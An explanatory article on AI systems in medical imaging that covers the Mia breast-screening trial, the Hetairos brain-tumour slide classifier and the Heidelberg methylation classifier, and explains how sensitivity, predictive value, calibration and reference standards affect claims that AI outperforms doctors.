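# AI that outperforms doctors at finding patterns in medical images, and how its findings should be checked

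## How medical images are read and how readers are scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medical imaging analyse an X-ray, a scan or a picture of tissue and return a result about disease, such as a score, a diagnosis or an outline around a suspicious spot. Some now find cancers that specialists miss, and some sort tumours into types that specialists cannot tell apart by eye. A doctor then has to decide whether to use the result in a patient's care, often without being able to confirm it by looking at the image again.

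In May 2023 Yvonne Cook, a woman in her sixties from Aberdeen, went for a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Her screening service was trying out an AI system named Mia alongside its usual human readers. Staff saw Mia's result only when those readers had decided not to recall a woman but Mia's score favoured recall. Cook got a letter asking her to return, and at the clinic she learned that the AI had prompted it. She had a small lobular cancer, the second most common type of breast cancer, and was treated with a drug that blocks oestrogen, two operations and a week of radiotherapy. In the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, Cook recalls hearing that the tumour was "too small to be detected by the human eye". That is probably too strong, because senior readers checked the area Mia had outlined before Cook was recalled,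 and their instructions were to recall women for visible signs, including subtle ones, so someone could see something once the outline showed where to look.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the whole GEMINI trial run, which covered 10,889 women. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the usual readers had passed. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 of those had cancer. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, the area Mia had outlined looked the same on an earlier mammogram. In another 30%, the area had benign features, and the rest included calcified blood vessels and old surgical scars.

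A clinician who sees one of these flags does not yet know which group it belongs to. The Irish Times (2023) described Éva Ambrózay, a Hungarian radiologist with more than two decades of experience, studying areas that software had circled on a mammogram in which two colleagues had found no sign of cancer. She ordered a biopsy, the removal of a little tissue for testing. A clinician in her position has to consider whether the circled area is cancer, and whether the software's record in other hospitals holds for this one, with its own machines and patients. She also has to consider whether the woman would be better off for learning of a cancer now, and which to trust when the software and the specialists disagree.

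### What readers look at, and what they decide

Radiologists interpret images of the inside of the body. A standard screening mammogram consists of two X-ray views of each breast. A tumour may appear as a white mass, a cluster of tiny calcium specks or a distortion of the surrounding tissue. Dense normal tissue is also white and can hide it. In computed tomography (CT), a computer builds cross-sections from X-rays taken at many angles. A single chest scan can contain 3,000 images, and a reader may be searching them for a nodule a few millimetres wide. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a magnetic field and radio waves. It distinguishes soft tissues well, so it is the usual way to examine a suspected brain tumour.

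Pathologists examine tissue removed from the body by surgery or with a needle. A laboratory cuts the tissue into very thin sections and stains them, most often with one dye that turns cell nuclei blue-purple and another that turns the rest pink. The pathologist then uses a microscope to judge the size and texture of the nuclei and how the cells are arranged. A scanner can also turn the complete section into a whole-slide image that software can analyse. This image takes up a hundred to a thousand times the storage of a typical radiology image.

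Both professions detect abnormalities, classify them and help decide what to do about them. Detection means noticing that something abnormal is there, and classification means saying what it is. The decision about what to do comes afterwards and draws on more than the image. In Cook's case, Mia did only the detection, recommending a recall and outlining the suspicious area. Doctors established that the tumour was lobular and grade 2 (the middle of three grades of abnormality), and doctors and patient decided on surgery. A system that is excellent at one of these tasks may be useless at another, so a claim that an AI "outperforms doctors" should specify the task.

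In US breast screening, one reader usually examines each mammogram. The British National Health Service (NHS), like most European programmes, uses double reading, in which two people examine every mammogram and a further review, called arbitration, settles whether to recall the woman. Not all readers are radiologists; the NHS document *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* also covers breast clinicians and senior radiographers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on records from five NHS services with differing practices. Some services sent only disagreements to arbitration, while others sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. In four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. The human standard that an AI has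 to beat may therefore be the decision of one reader, or of two readers and an arbitration panel.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Scoring a reader starts with four counts. True positives (TP) are people with the disease whom the reader flags, and false negatives (FN) are people with the disease whom the reader passes. False positives (FP) are people without the disease whom the reader flags, and true negatives (TN) are people without it whom the reader passes. The three basic measures follow:

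- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the disease whom the reader correctly leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who have the disease.

Sensitivity and specificity describe the reader, but a patient who has just received a recall letter wants to know how likely she is to have cancer. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. In an invented programme, a reader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. The reader flags 80 of the cancers and 5% of the 9,900 healthy women, which makes 495 false alarms. Of the 575 alarms, 80 are cancers, so the PPV is 14%. If the disease were ten times rarer and the reader performed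 the same, the PPV would be about 1.6%.

| Per 10,000 women screened | 1 in 100 has cancer | 1 in 1,000 has cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 100 | 10 |
| Cancers flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 500 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 1.6% |

The false alarms hardly move, because nearly everyone was healthy to begin with, while the true alarms fall by nine tenths. In general, if p is the share of people who have the disease,

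PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

In a test set where half the cases are cancers, the same reader would have a PPV of 94%, but that figure would not apply to a screening clinic's patients.

GEMINI shows the effect in real data. Routine double reading had a PPV of about 22%. Mia's extra flags came up for review after the human readers had already found 106 cancers, so cancer was very rare among the remaining women. Of the 1,345 extra flags, 11 marked cancers, which is 0.8%, or one in 122. That figure is a minimum, since some of the dismissed flags may yet turn out to have marked real cancers. After senior readers had sorted the flags, one in five of the women recalled had cancer, about the same as in ordinary screening. Their review made the output usable, and 63% of the reviews took half a minute or less.

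Small differences in specificity call for the same caution. In the archive study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI's specificity was 94.3% and the first human reader's was 95.2%, close enough for the AI to count as no worse under the study's preset margin. Among the 9,900 healthy women in the invented example, that difference would mean about 89 more false alarms from the AI, nearly a fifth more than from the human reader.

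### Moving the threshold

Most AI systems produce a score rather than a yes or no. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital recalls women whose score is above a chosen cut-off, called the operating point. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of cancer only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. De Vries and colleagues calculated that a stricter operating point would have reduced Mia's extra flags from 1,345 to 896, the resulting recalls from 55 to 45, and the cancers found from 11 to 10. Accuracy statistics cannot settle whether finding one more cancer is worth 449 more reviews and ten more recalls, because that depends on values and staffing.

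The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the possible trade-offs between sensitivity and specificity. It plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) as the cut-off moves from the strictest setting to the loosest. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

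The AUC is convenient for comparing systems, but it measures only ranking, and a hospital has to work at one operating point. When Google's system ran silently at two London services, its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the archive study. Yet at one of the services it initially flagged an unworkable 11.3% of women, against 3.8% for the first human reader, because the cut-off had been chosen on older images and did not suit the newer ones.

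### What counts as the truth

All of these measures need a reference standard, the evidence that researchers take as the truth. Researchers use the pathologist's report if a woman had a biopsy or an operation. When a woman was not recalled, there is no tissue to examine, so they have to wait and see whether a cancer appears.

Some cancers are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next round. The NHS, in *Reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers and cancers following previous assessment*, asks services to track these interval cancers because their rate shows how well a whole programme performs. An interval cancer is not necessarily a reader's mistake. According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme*, about 20% were missed at the previous screen, usually because the changes were too faint to notice except in hindsight. In *Retrospective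 evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms from 119 Swiss cases and still found no abnormality in 69%. Some of those tumours had presumably not yet formed, or were too small to show.

The score depends heavily on how much of this later disease the reference standard includes. The data of Kelly and colleagues contain 876 cancers found at screening, 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the next round, about three years later. If only the cancers found at screening count, the programme found all of them by definition. Its sensitivity falls to 72% when interval cancers are included and to 44% when next-round cancers are added. The AI's sensitivity in the same study was 91% on the narrowest standard and 54% on the widest, so two papers could report both figures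 for the same system. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, shows the same pattern in milder form, with an AUC of 0.98 for cancers found at screening and 0.93 when interval cancers were included.

The narrow standard inflates everyone's scores and, worse, hides the cases in which an AI might be ahead of people. If nobody had acted on Mia's flag in Cook's case, a study limited to cancers found at screening would have recorded that flag as a false alarm. The wide standard corrects this, but it also counts as missed some tumours that did not exist when the readers looked.

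Researchers must also decide how closely an AI's mark must match the cancer's location to count as correct. Google's system flagged 25% of the women who went on to have interval cancers. Among those it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88% of cases and the exact lesion in 58%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms, another AI model marked the right site in 35% and a wrong one in 24%. If a study scores only whether the AI flagged a woman with cancer, a mark in the wrong place still counts as a success, but it could lead to a biopsy of healthy tissue.

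### From specified features to learned patterns

Researchers began building diagnostic computer programs in the late 1950s, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial computer-aided detection system for mammography, ImageChecker. Programs of this kind followed steps that people had specified. They cleaned up the image, divided it into regions, measured properties that the designers considered informative (compactness, size, brightness compared with the surroundings) and marked the regions whose measurements passed a threshold. They tended to be sensitive but to raise many false alarms. A 2008 systematic review concluded that they did not significantly increase the number of cancers found, but led more women to return for needless tests.

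Current systems learn from outcomes instead. Developers give the program many images and a record of who turned out to have cancer. The program repeatedly scores the images, compares the scores with the recorded outcomes and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Nobody has to tell it about calcium specks, so it can pick up patterns that no designer thought of, and its mistakes need not resemble human ones. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study*, on an earlier version of Google's system, shows one cancer that the AI caught and all six American readers missed, and another that all six readers caught and the AI missed.

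The older programs had the advantage that a designer could say what a mark stood for, whereas a learned score comes without a reason. Kelly and colleagues ran into this problem because the NHS screening software required staff to enter a reason for each recall, and the AI did not supply one. Training also rewards the use of anything in the images that correlates with the recorded outcome, even if it is unrelated to the disease.

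### Reliability and relevance

Apart from whose judgement should stand, the questions the clinician faced at the start are about reliability and relevance. Reliability is about whether the finding is correct, and whether similar findings will be correct in this hospital and with these patients. Relevance is about whether knowing the finding can improve the patient's care or outcome.

Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUC measure reliability, not what happens to the patient afterwards. A system could be right about every tumour it marks and still help nobody if treatment would have gone just as well a year later, or if the tumours would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis).

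Tissue samples confirmed the 11 extra cancers in GEMINI, so those flags were correct. Seven of the cancers were invasive, and four were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. It is much harder to say how much the women gained from early detection. Cook believes that without the AI her cancer would have surfaced up to three years later and needed harsher treatment. She may well be right, and the doctors judged the tumour aggressive, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. De Vries and colleagues published before the three-year follow-up for interval cancers, and even that will show what happened to the group rather than to her.

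The relevance of a finding also affects how reliable it needs to be. A false alarm that leads to a second mammogram gives a woman some anxious days, but one that leads to surgery does far more harm. A PPV of 20% is ordinary for ordering a second mammogram but would be indefensible for deciding to operate.

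## How an AI system classifies a tumour or matches it to a reference database

Mia gives each mammogram a single score, because a screening programme only has to decide whom to recall. A pathologist diagnosing a brain tumour has to choose from a much longer list, since the World Health Organization's 2021 classification distinguishes 108 subtypes of brain and spinal cord tumour. Many look alike under the microscope, and some can be diagnosed only by testing the tumour's DNA. The most detailed DNA test measures methylation, the pattern of methyl groups on the DNA. It costs about €400 a case, typically takes two weeks and needs more tissue than some biopsies provide.

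Jin, Shmatko and colleagues (2026), in *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model for predicting central nervous system*, describe an AI system that predicts the result of the methylation test from an ordinary stained slide in about 12 minutes. They trained it on 4,803 slides from Heidelberg University Hospital, and it outperformed five neuropathologists who had only the slides.

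### From one slide to many tiles

A whole-slide image is too large for a neural network to process in one piece, so Hetairos finds the tissue, masks any ink marks and cuts the remaining tissue into square tiles. Each tile is about 128 micrometres across, slightly more than the thickness of a sheet of paper. Hetairos discards tiles that are blurred or nearly empty.

Each remaining tile goes through Prov-GigaPath, a vision transformer (a type of neural network for images) that other researchers had trained on a very large collection of pathology slides. The network turns the tile into 1,536 numbers, or features. Most of these have no name that a pathologist would recognize. The features work like coordinates, so tiles with similar-looking tissue tend to lie close together. A slide with n usable tiles becomes a table with n rows and 1,536 columns. Jin and colleagues got similar results with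 UNI, another pretrained network, so the method does not seem to depend on one particular set of features.

### Pooling the tiles

The training label applies to the whole slide. Nobody marks which tiles contain the telling tissue, and a slide may include blood, scar or healthy brain as well as tumour. A plain average of the tiles would let that other tissue dilute the tumour. Attention pooling gives each tile a weight instead:

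a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

z = Σ_i a_i h_i

Here h_i is the list of features for tile i, and s_i is a score that a small network computes from those features. The first formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The second multiplies each tile's features by its weight and adds up the results, which gives a single list of features, z, for the slide. Training adjusts the small network to give higher scores to tiles that help predict the label.

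In an invented example, a slide has three tiles and each tile has two features instead of 1,536. The first feature is high where tumour cells are crowded, and the second is high in connective tissue.

| Tile | Features | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, crowded tumour cells | (0.9, 0.1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| B, mostly tumour | (0.7, 0.2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| C, connective tissue | (0.1, 0.8) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

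The pooled first feature is 0.665 × 0.9 + 0.245 × 0.7 + 0.090 × 0.1 = 0.78, and the second is 0.19. A plain average would have given 0.57 and 0.37, which looks much less like tumour.

Hetairos uses a more elaborate method, a modified version of a model named TransMIL. In simple attention pooling, a tile's score depends only on that tile, and its features enter the sum unchanged. TransMIL first runs two rounds of self-attention. In each round, it computes how strongly each tile relates to every other tile and replaces that tile's features with a weighted mixture of all the tiles' features. A patch of loosely packed cells can therefore contribute differently on a slide with a lot of dead tissue than on a slide with none. The table also has an extra row, the class token, which doesn't represent a tile. This row gathers information from the tiles during both rounds, and the model uses it as the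 summary instead of a weighted sum.

Comparing every pair of tiles takes a lot of computation. A slide with 10,000 tiles has 100 million pairs, so Hetairos uses an approximation (Nyström attention) that avoids computing every one. It also splits the tiles at random into three groups and summarizes each group in 512 numbers. During training, the model has to predict the slide's label from each group alone, which discourages it from relying on a handful of tiles. An extra training term teaches the model to represent slides of the same tumour type similarly and slides of different types differently.

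### From the slide to 102 probabilities

The patient's age and the tumour's location can join the slide summary at this point. Hetairos encodes age as 32 numbers and location as one of seven regions, such as the spine. Both are optional, and the developers randomly left them out during part of the training so that the system would also work without them. A final network then computes one score for each of 102 tumour subtypes, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

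p_k = exp(o_k) / Σ_l exp(o_l)

This is the same calculation that produced the attention weights, but applied to tumour types (o_k is the score for type k). Suppose the final network scores the three-tile slide 3 for medulloblastoma, 1 for ependymoma and 0 for meningioma. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Hetairos runs ten copies of the pooling model, each trained from a different random start, and averages their probabilities. It predicts the type with the highest average probability and uses that probability as its confidence.

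The report also includes a coloured map of the slide, which shows pathologists the diagnosis the program predicted for each small block of five by five tiles.

### Finding the nearest stored cases

The same kind of slide summary can also serve for image retrieval, in which a program searches an archive for old cases that resemble the new one. The archive holds a list of features for each past slide together with the patient's confirmed diagnosis. The program computes the distance between the new list, q, and each stored list, r:

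d(q, r) = √( Σ_j (q_j − r_j)² )

It then returns the cases with the smallest distances. The slide from the example has pooled features (0.78, 0.19). If the archive contains a medulloblastoma at (0.80, 0.25), an ependymoma at (0.60, 0.30) and a meningioma at (0.20, 0.90), their distances from the slide are 0.06, 0.21 and 0.92, so the medulloblastoma ranks first.

Retrieval lets the pathologist compare the old slides with the new one and decide whether the resemblance is convincing, which is hard to do with a probability alone. A hospital can also add a newly described tumour type by storing a few examples, without retraining the network. But a wrong diagnosis in the archive is carried over to the new patient, and common tumours can crowd rare ones out of the results because the archive holds more of them.

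To measure the accuracy of retrieval, researchers hide the diagnosis of a known case, retrieve its nearest neighbours and count how often their diagnoses match the hidden one. They have to exclude other slides from the same patient, because matches to the same tumour would inflate the score. Accuracy also depends on the features used for the search. When Jin and colleagues plotted Hetairos's slide summaries, the slides clustered by broad tumour family, but less distinctly than in methylation data. A search on such summaries would probably find the right family more often than the right subtype.

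### The molecular classifier that supplies the labels

The Heidelberg methylation classifier is an AI system that also sorts brain tumours, but it uses molecular data instead of images. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* (Al Sharie, Sawaftah and colleagues, 2025) explains how a laboratory extracts DNA from the tumour and treats it with bisulfite, a chemical that alters cytosine, one of DNA's building blocks, unless it carries a methyl group. An array then measures methylation at several hundred thousand sites, giving each a value between 0 (unmethylated) and 1 (fully methylated). The pattern comes partly from the type of cell in which the tumour began and partly from changes during the cancer's growth, and it survives well in preserved tissue.

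The version that the Heidelberg group published in 2018 was trained on 2,801 reference samples, covering 82 tumour classes and nine classes of normal or other control tissue. It is a random forest, a collection of 10,000 decision trees. At each branch, a tree checks whether the methylation at one site is above or below some level, and at the end of the path it votes for a class. The reference samples shaped the trees during training, but the forest does not look them up when it classifies a new tumour, even though people often call this "matching" the tumour to the reference set.

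A second statistical model converts the trees' votes into calibrated scores, because the share of trees that vote for a class is not a reliable probability. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* notes that these scores add up to 1 across all the classes. The developers recommended treating a score of 0.9 or more as a match, although a threshold of 0.84 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity in their data, and some hospitals adopted that threshold.

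Jin and colleagues used a later version of this classifier to label Hetairos's training slides, after merging its 184 classes into 102. They also used its labels as the reference standard for most of their tests. An accuracy of 75% for Hetairos therefore mostly means that it agreed with the methylation classifier 75% of the time. If the methylation classifier is wrong about a tumour and Hetairos is right, Hetairos's answer counts as an error.

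### What the methylation classifier changed in practice

The methylation classifier led to a new diagnosis in up to 12% of prospective cases, its developers reported in 2018. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a review, reports that the classifier matched the pathologist's diagnosis in 60.4% of 1,104 new samples.

Two later series come from centres that receive difficult cases. *Methylation array profiling of adult brain tumours* (Jaunmuktane, Capper and colleagues, 2019) describes 325 cases at a London hospital, using a threshold of 0.84. *Impact of the methylation classifier and ancillary methods on CNS tumor diagnostics* (Wu, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2021) applies the same threshold to 1,045 cases that outside hospitals sent to the US National Cancer Institute.

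| | London | National Cancer Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 325 | 1,045 |
| Cases that reached the threshold | 179 (55%) | 694 (66%) |
| Of these, new diagnosis | 45 | 187 |
| Of these, same diagnosis made more specific | 86 | 137 |
| Of these, diagnosis confirmed | 44 | 369 |
| New diagnoses as a share of cases over the threshold | 25% | 27% |
| New diagnoses as a share of all referred cases | 14% | 18% |

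The headline figures of about a quarter exclude every case in which the classifier gave no confident answer. The share of all referred cases is closer to what a doctor can expect when she sends off a sample, but those cases were tumours that someone already found puzzling. The share would presumably be lower among ordinary brain tumours.

A new diagnosis is not necessarily correct either, since the final diagnosis in these series already took the classifier's result into account. Some of the evidence from Wu and colleagues is more independent. Among 160 high-scoring tumours that had arrived with a diagnosis of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, the classifier put 15 in another class. The researchers found other evidence for the new diagnosis in all 15, including six that carried the mutation that defines a different kind of glioma. In London, Jaunmuktane and colleagues judged none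 of the 179 high-scoring results misleading, though four contributed nothing useful.

### Later versions

Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, present version 12.8 of the classifier, which was trained on 7,495 profiles and distinguishes 184 subclasses. They tested it by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on four fifths of the samples and testing it on the remaining fifth. It put 95% of samples in the correct subclass. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes, was 0.028, where 0 is perfect. When it was wrong, it mostly confused closely related subclasses.

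Because errors cluster in this way, version 12.8 also adds up the probabilities of related subclasses. If two subclasses of the same family score 0.48 and 0.46, neither comes near the threshold, but the family scores 0.94. Al Sharie and colleagues give the example of a tumour at the back of the brain that scores 0.94 for a family of ependymomas and 0.87 for one class within it. The laboratory would report a match to the family only. They also cite expert guidance that scores form a continuum, so a result just under the threshold can still support a diagnosis if it is consistent with the tumour's appearance under the microscope and the other test results.

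The new version is probably better than the old one, but one comparison exaggerates the gain. Sill and colleagues found that version 11 scored at least 0.7 on only 82% of the 97,213 samples on which version 12.8 did. Selecting samples this way excluded any tumour that the old version classified confidently and the new one did not. More convincingly, *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* reports that re-analysing a national cohort of childhood tumours with version 12.5 produced more confident matches and changed several diagnoses.

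The cross-validation figure also comes from reference samples with established classes, and tumours from new patients are harder to classify. Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, ran version 12.8 of the classifier on 75 brain and spinal tumours from children at a hospital in Qatar. It reached a score of 0.9 for a broad tumour group in 59 of them, but for a precise subclass in only 44. Since the list of classes keeps changing, *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas*, a review, recommends that every report state the version used. Otherwise a doctor might mistake a new label for a change in the tumour.

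### How far to trust a confidence of 0.8

If Hetairos is well calibrated, about 80% of its classifications at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A program can be well calibrated without being accurate. In a hospital where a fifth of the brain tumours are glioblastomas, a program that called every one a glioblastoma with a confidence of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would misclassify four-fifths of the tumours.

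Jin and colleagues first tested Hetairos on 1,102 slides from the same hospital as the training data. Its confidence was above 0.5 in 70% of cases, and its accuracy was 0.88 in those cases and 0.46 in the rest. They then tested it on 1,796 slides from nine outside collections in seven countries, 3,110 slides from a public atlas of brain tumours, and 210 new Heidelberg patients whose doctors did not see the results.

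| Test set | Reference standard | Share with confidence above 0.5 | Accuracy above 0.5 | Accuracy below 0.5 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Methylation class | 70% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Nine outside collections | Mostly methylation class | 55% | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Public atlas | Diagnosis under the microscope | 50% | 0.86 | 0.50 | about 0.68 |
| New Heidelberg patients | All tests combined | 63% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

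Overall accuracy fell from 75% to 68% in the outside collections, but accuracy within each confidence group barely changed. Nearly all of the drop came from a larger share of slides being placed in the low-confidence group. This is encouraging because the system marked its weaker results as low-confidence.

A group's average accuracy does not apply to every slide in it. The high-confidence group covers scores from 0.5 to 1, so a slide at 0.55 is near the bottom. A pathologist who told a surgeon that such a diagnosis was 88% certain would be quoting the average for much clearer cases. If the system is well calibrated, the diagnosis has about a 55% chance of being correct. The chance may be slightly higher, because Hetairos's accuracy matched or exceeded its stated confidence in the outside collections.

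A low-confidence prediction can still be useful. The correct subtype was among Hetairos's three most likely answers in 71% of low-confidence cases, both internally and in the outside collections. Cutting 102 possibilities to three may let a pathologist identify the subtype with one extra stain or gene test. Many high-confidence errors were wrong about the subtype but right about the broad tumour family, which was correct in 96% of high-confidence predictions in the outside collections.

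The selection of cases makes these figures somewhat optimistic. The main tests left out tumours on which the methylation classifier scored 0.8 or less. In the six outside collections where this filter removed samples or could have, it kept 1,666 of 2,250. The quarter or so it excluded were presumably more ambiguous. Among the new Heidelberg patients, Hetairos was correct in 100 of 106 cases (94%) when both systems were confident, but in 20 of 27 (74%) when Hetairos was confident and the methylation score was low. The lower figure is still respectable for tumours that the more expensive test could not classify confidently.

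Hetairos is also weak on rare tumours. Its average confidence was below 0.25 for 12 subtypes, each with fewer than 20 training examples. When it was wrong, it tended to choose a more common class. Low confidence is appropriate for these tumours, but the study provides little evidence of how well calibrated the system is for any one of them. For 30 of the 102 subtypes, the internal validation set contained one slide or none. More training data would help slowly, since accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of training cases.

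### What a match leaves open

All of these probabilities rest on the assumption that the right answer is on the list. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so scores of −5, −7 and −8 would give medulloblastoma the same 84.4% probability as the scores of 3, 1 and 0 in the earlier example. All three types could fit the tumour badly, and the probabilities would still add up to 1. A random forest has the same limitation, because each tree has to vote for one of its classes. Unfamiliar tissue will often split the vote and produce a low score, but this isn't guaranteed.

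Retrieval also always returns a nearest case, even when the match is poor. If a slide of some unrelated tissue had the features (−3, 4), the closest case in the three-case archive would be the meningioma, at a distance of about 4.5. That is roughly 70 times the distance between the first slide and the medulloblastoma it matched. Users can't see this difference if the program shows only the ranking, so it needs to show the distance or apply a limit to it.

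Wu and colleagues set such a limit when they searched methylation data (not images) for the 15 nearest reference tumours. For one pilocytic astrocytoma, a child-type tumour that had scored only 0.73 on the classifier, all 15 neighbours were within the limit and belonged to the same type, which strengthened the diagnosis. The search did worse with a recently discovered spinal ependymoma that has extra copies of the MYCN gene. The reference set had no examples of it, and the nearest neighbours often included glioblastomas with a MYCN alteration. The two tumours share an important genetic change, but a diagnosis of glioblastoma would have been wrong. The researchers recognized the ependymomas from the extra gene copies.

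A classifier can also mistake tissue that is not tumour at all for a tumour. Moosa and colleagues tested ten non-tumour samples, including malformed blood vessels and brain tissue associated with epilepsy, with the Heidelberg classifier and with Methylscape, a separate methylation classifier from the US National Institutes of Health. Methylscape gave four of the ten a score above 0.9 for a broad category, and for three of those four the category was low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Those three samples actually came from a cavernous angioma (a cluster of abnormal blood vessels), a case of tuberous sclerosis and a malformation of the brain's outer layer. Pathologists rechecked the slides and confirmed that there was no glioma. If doctors had relied on the score, a child could have had cancer treatment for a benign lesion.

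The Heidelberg classifier did not make this mistake. It scored above 0.9 on only two of the ten samples, and every result above 0.3 was a match to normal tissue. Its reference set includes control tissue, so it can classify a sample as normal. Ten samples are too few to estimate how often either system fails, but three confident errors show that a score above 0.9 does not by itself establish that a tumour is present.

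Control classes can lead a classifier to miss a tumour. A biopsy from the tumour's edge may contain mostly healthy or inflamed brain, and the classifier may then correctly recognize most of the cells but miss the cancer among them. Wu and colleagues found suspected glioblastomas that had matched control or inflammatory tissue. When they estimated the normal cells' contribution and subtracted it, the profile of a glioblastoma remained.

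## Testing whether the AI outperforms human readers

People who call a medical AI system "superhuman" may mean that it is more accurate than one doctor, that it is more accurate than a hospital's whole decision-making procedure, or that it can do something no doctor can do from the same image. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a system when the others are false.

Researchers can show that an AI is better than a human reader by having both judge the same cases and scoring their answers against the same reference standard. The reader should be typical of the people who do the job and have the information they would have at work. Because readers vary a lot, comparing the AI with the average of many readers is more informative than showing that it outperforms one.

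Few patients depend on a single reader who has only an image. To show that an AI is better than the whole human procedure, researchers have to compare it with the final decision, which is based on second opinions, arbitration, earlier images and any extra tests. They also need a reference standard from outside that procedure, because if the hospital's final diagnosis counts as the truth, the AI can at best match the hospital.

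The claim that an AI can do what no human reader can is the hardest to support. The correct answers have to come from something other than a reader's judgment, such as a molecular test or whether the patient later develops the disease, and skilled readers have to fail even after studying examples with the answers. A low average score among readers isn't enough, because for each case at least one of them may have been right.

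Hetairos and Google's mammography system each learned one task from a large collection of labelled images. Their results don't show how well a general-purpose chatbot would read a scan, so a chatbot would need its own comparison with human readers.

### Hetairos against five neuropathologists

Jin and colleagues set aside 210 slides from their Heidelberg collection and sent digital scans of them to five board-certified neuropathologists. For each slide, the pathologists chose and ranked up to three diagnoses from the same 102 subtypes that Hetairos uses.

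| | Hetairos | Average of the five pathologists | Lowest and highest pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 68% | 30% | 18% and 36% |
| Correct subtype among three choices | 84% | 50% | 31% and 70% |

The best pathologist's first choice was correct about half as often as Hetairos's. The gap narrowed with three choices, so the pathologists often shortlisted the right subtype but could not pick it out.

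Hetairos and the pathologists received only the slide. This was a fair test of interpreting slides, but it deprived the pathologists of much more information. Hetairos went without two optional inputs, the patient's age and the tumour's location. A neuropathologist at work would know both, and would usually order special stains and antibody tests before making a diagnosis. Jin and colleagues point out that the experiment is closer to everyday practice in hospitals that can't afford those tests.

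The test also had an unusual mix of cases, with one to three slides of each tumour type, so a very rare tumour counted about as much as a glioblastoma. In the whole Heidelberg collection, about 30% of cases belong to the family of adult gliomas that includes glioblastoma. Hetairos and the pathologists would presumably both do better on an ordinary mix, and Hetairos did score 75% in its internal validation. It is harder to predict how the gap between them would change. Pathologists have far more practice with common tumours, but Hetairos was also trained on far more of them, and its lead came mainly from subtypes with more than ten training cases. On subtypes with fewer than ten, the pathologists did about as well as Hetairos. They correctly identified two of three metastatic melanomas and the only teratoma, both types that Hetairos had difficulty classifying.

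The most important limitation is that the pathologists had to identify each tumour's methylation class from a slide, when they would normally order a molecular test to establish it. The five had worked with methylation results before, but Hetairos had trained on thousands of slides labelled with the correct class. The experiment is good evidence that Hetairos predicts the test result from a slide better than an experienced pathologist does. This doesn't mean that pathologists misdiagnose 70% of brain tumours, since in practice they would not rely on the slide alone.

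It also doesn't show that people can't do the task. The pathologists averaged 30% accuracy without special training for the test, while guessing at random from 102 subtypes would give about 1%. They might improve considerably if they studied a few thousand slides alongside the methylation results.

The prospective evaluation, in which Hetairos was right for 74% of new Heidelberg patients, used a different group of 210 cases from August 2024 to June 2025. Jin and colleagues included only patients who needed molecular testing because the stained slide and antibody tests had not settled the diagnosis.

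No pathologist recorded a best guess from the slide alone in these cases, so the 74% cannot be compared with a human score. The reference standard was the hospital's own final diagnosis, so Hetairos could not outperform the hospital's procedure in this evaluation. But Hetairos was much faster. It could usually produce a result within a day or two of the operation, including staining and scanning, while the full procedure took about 16 days. Running Hetairos cost an estimated €1 to €2 a case.

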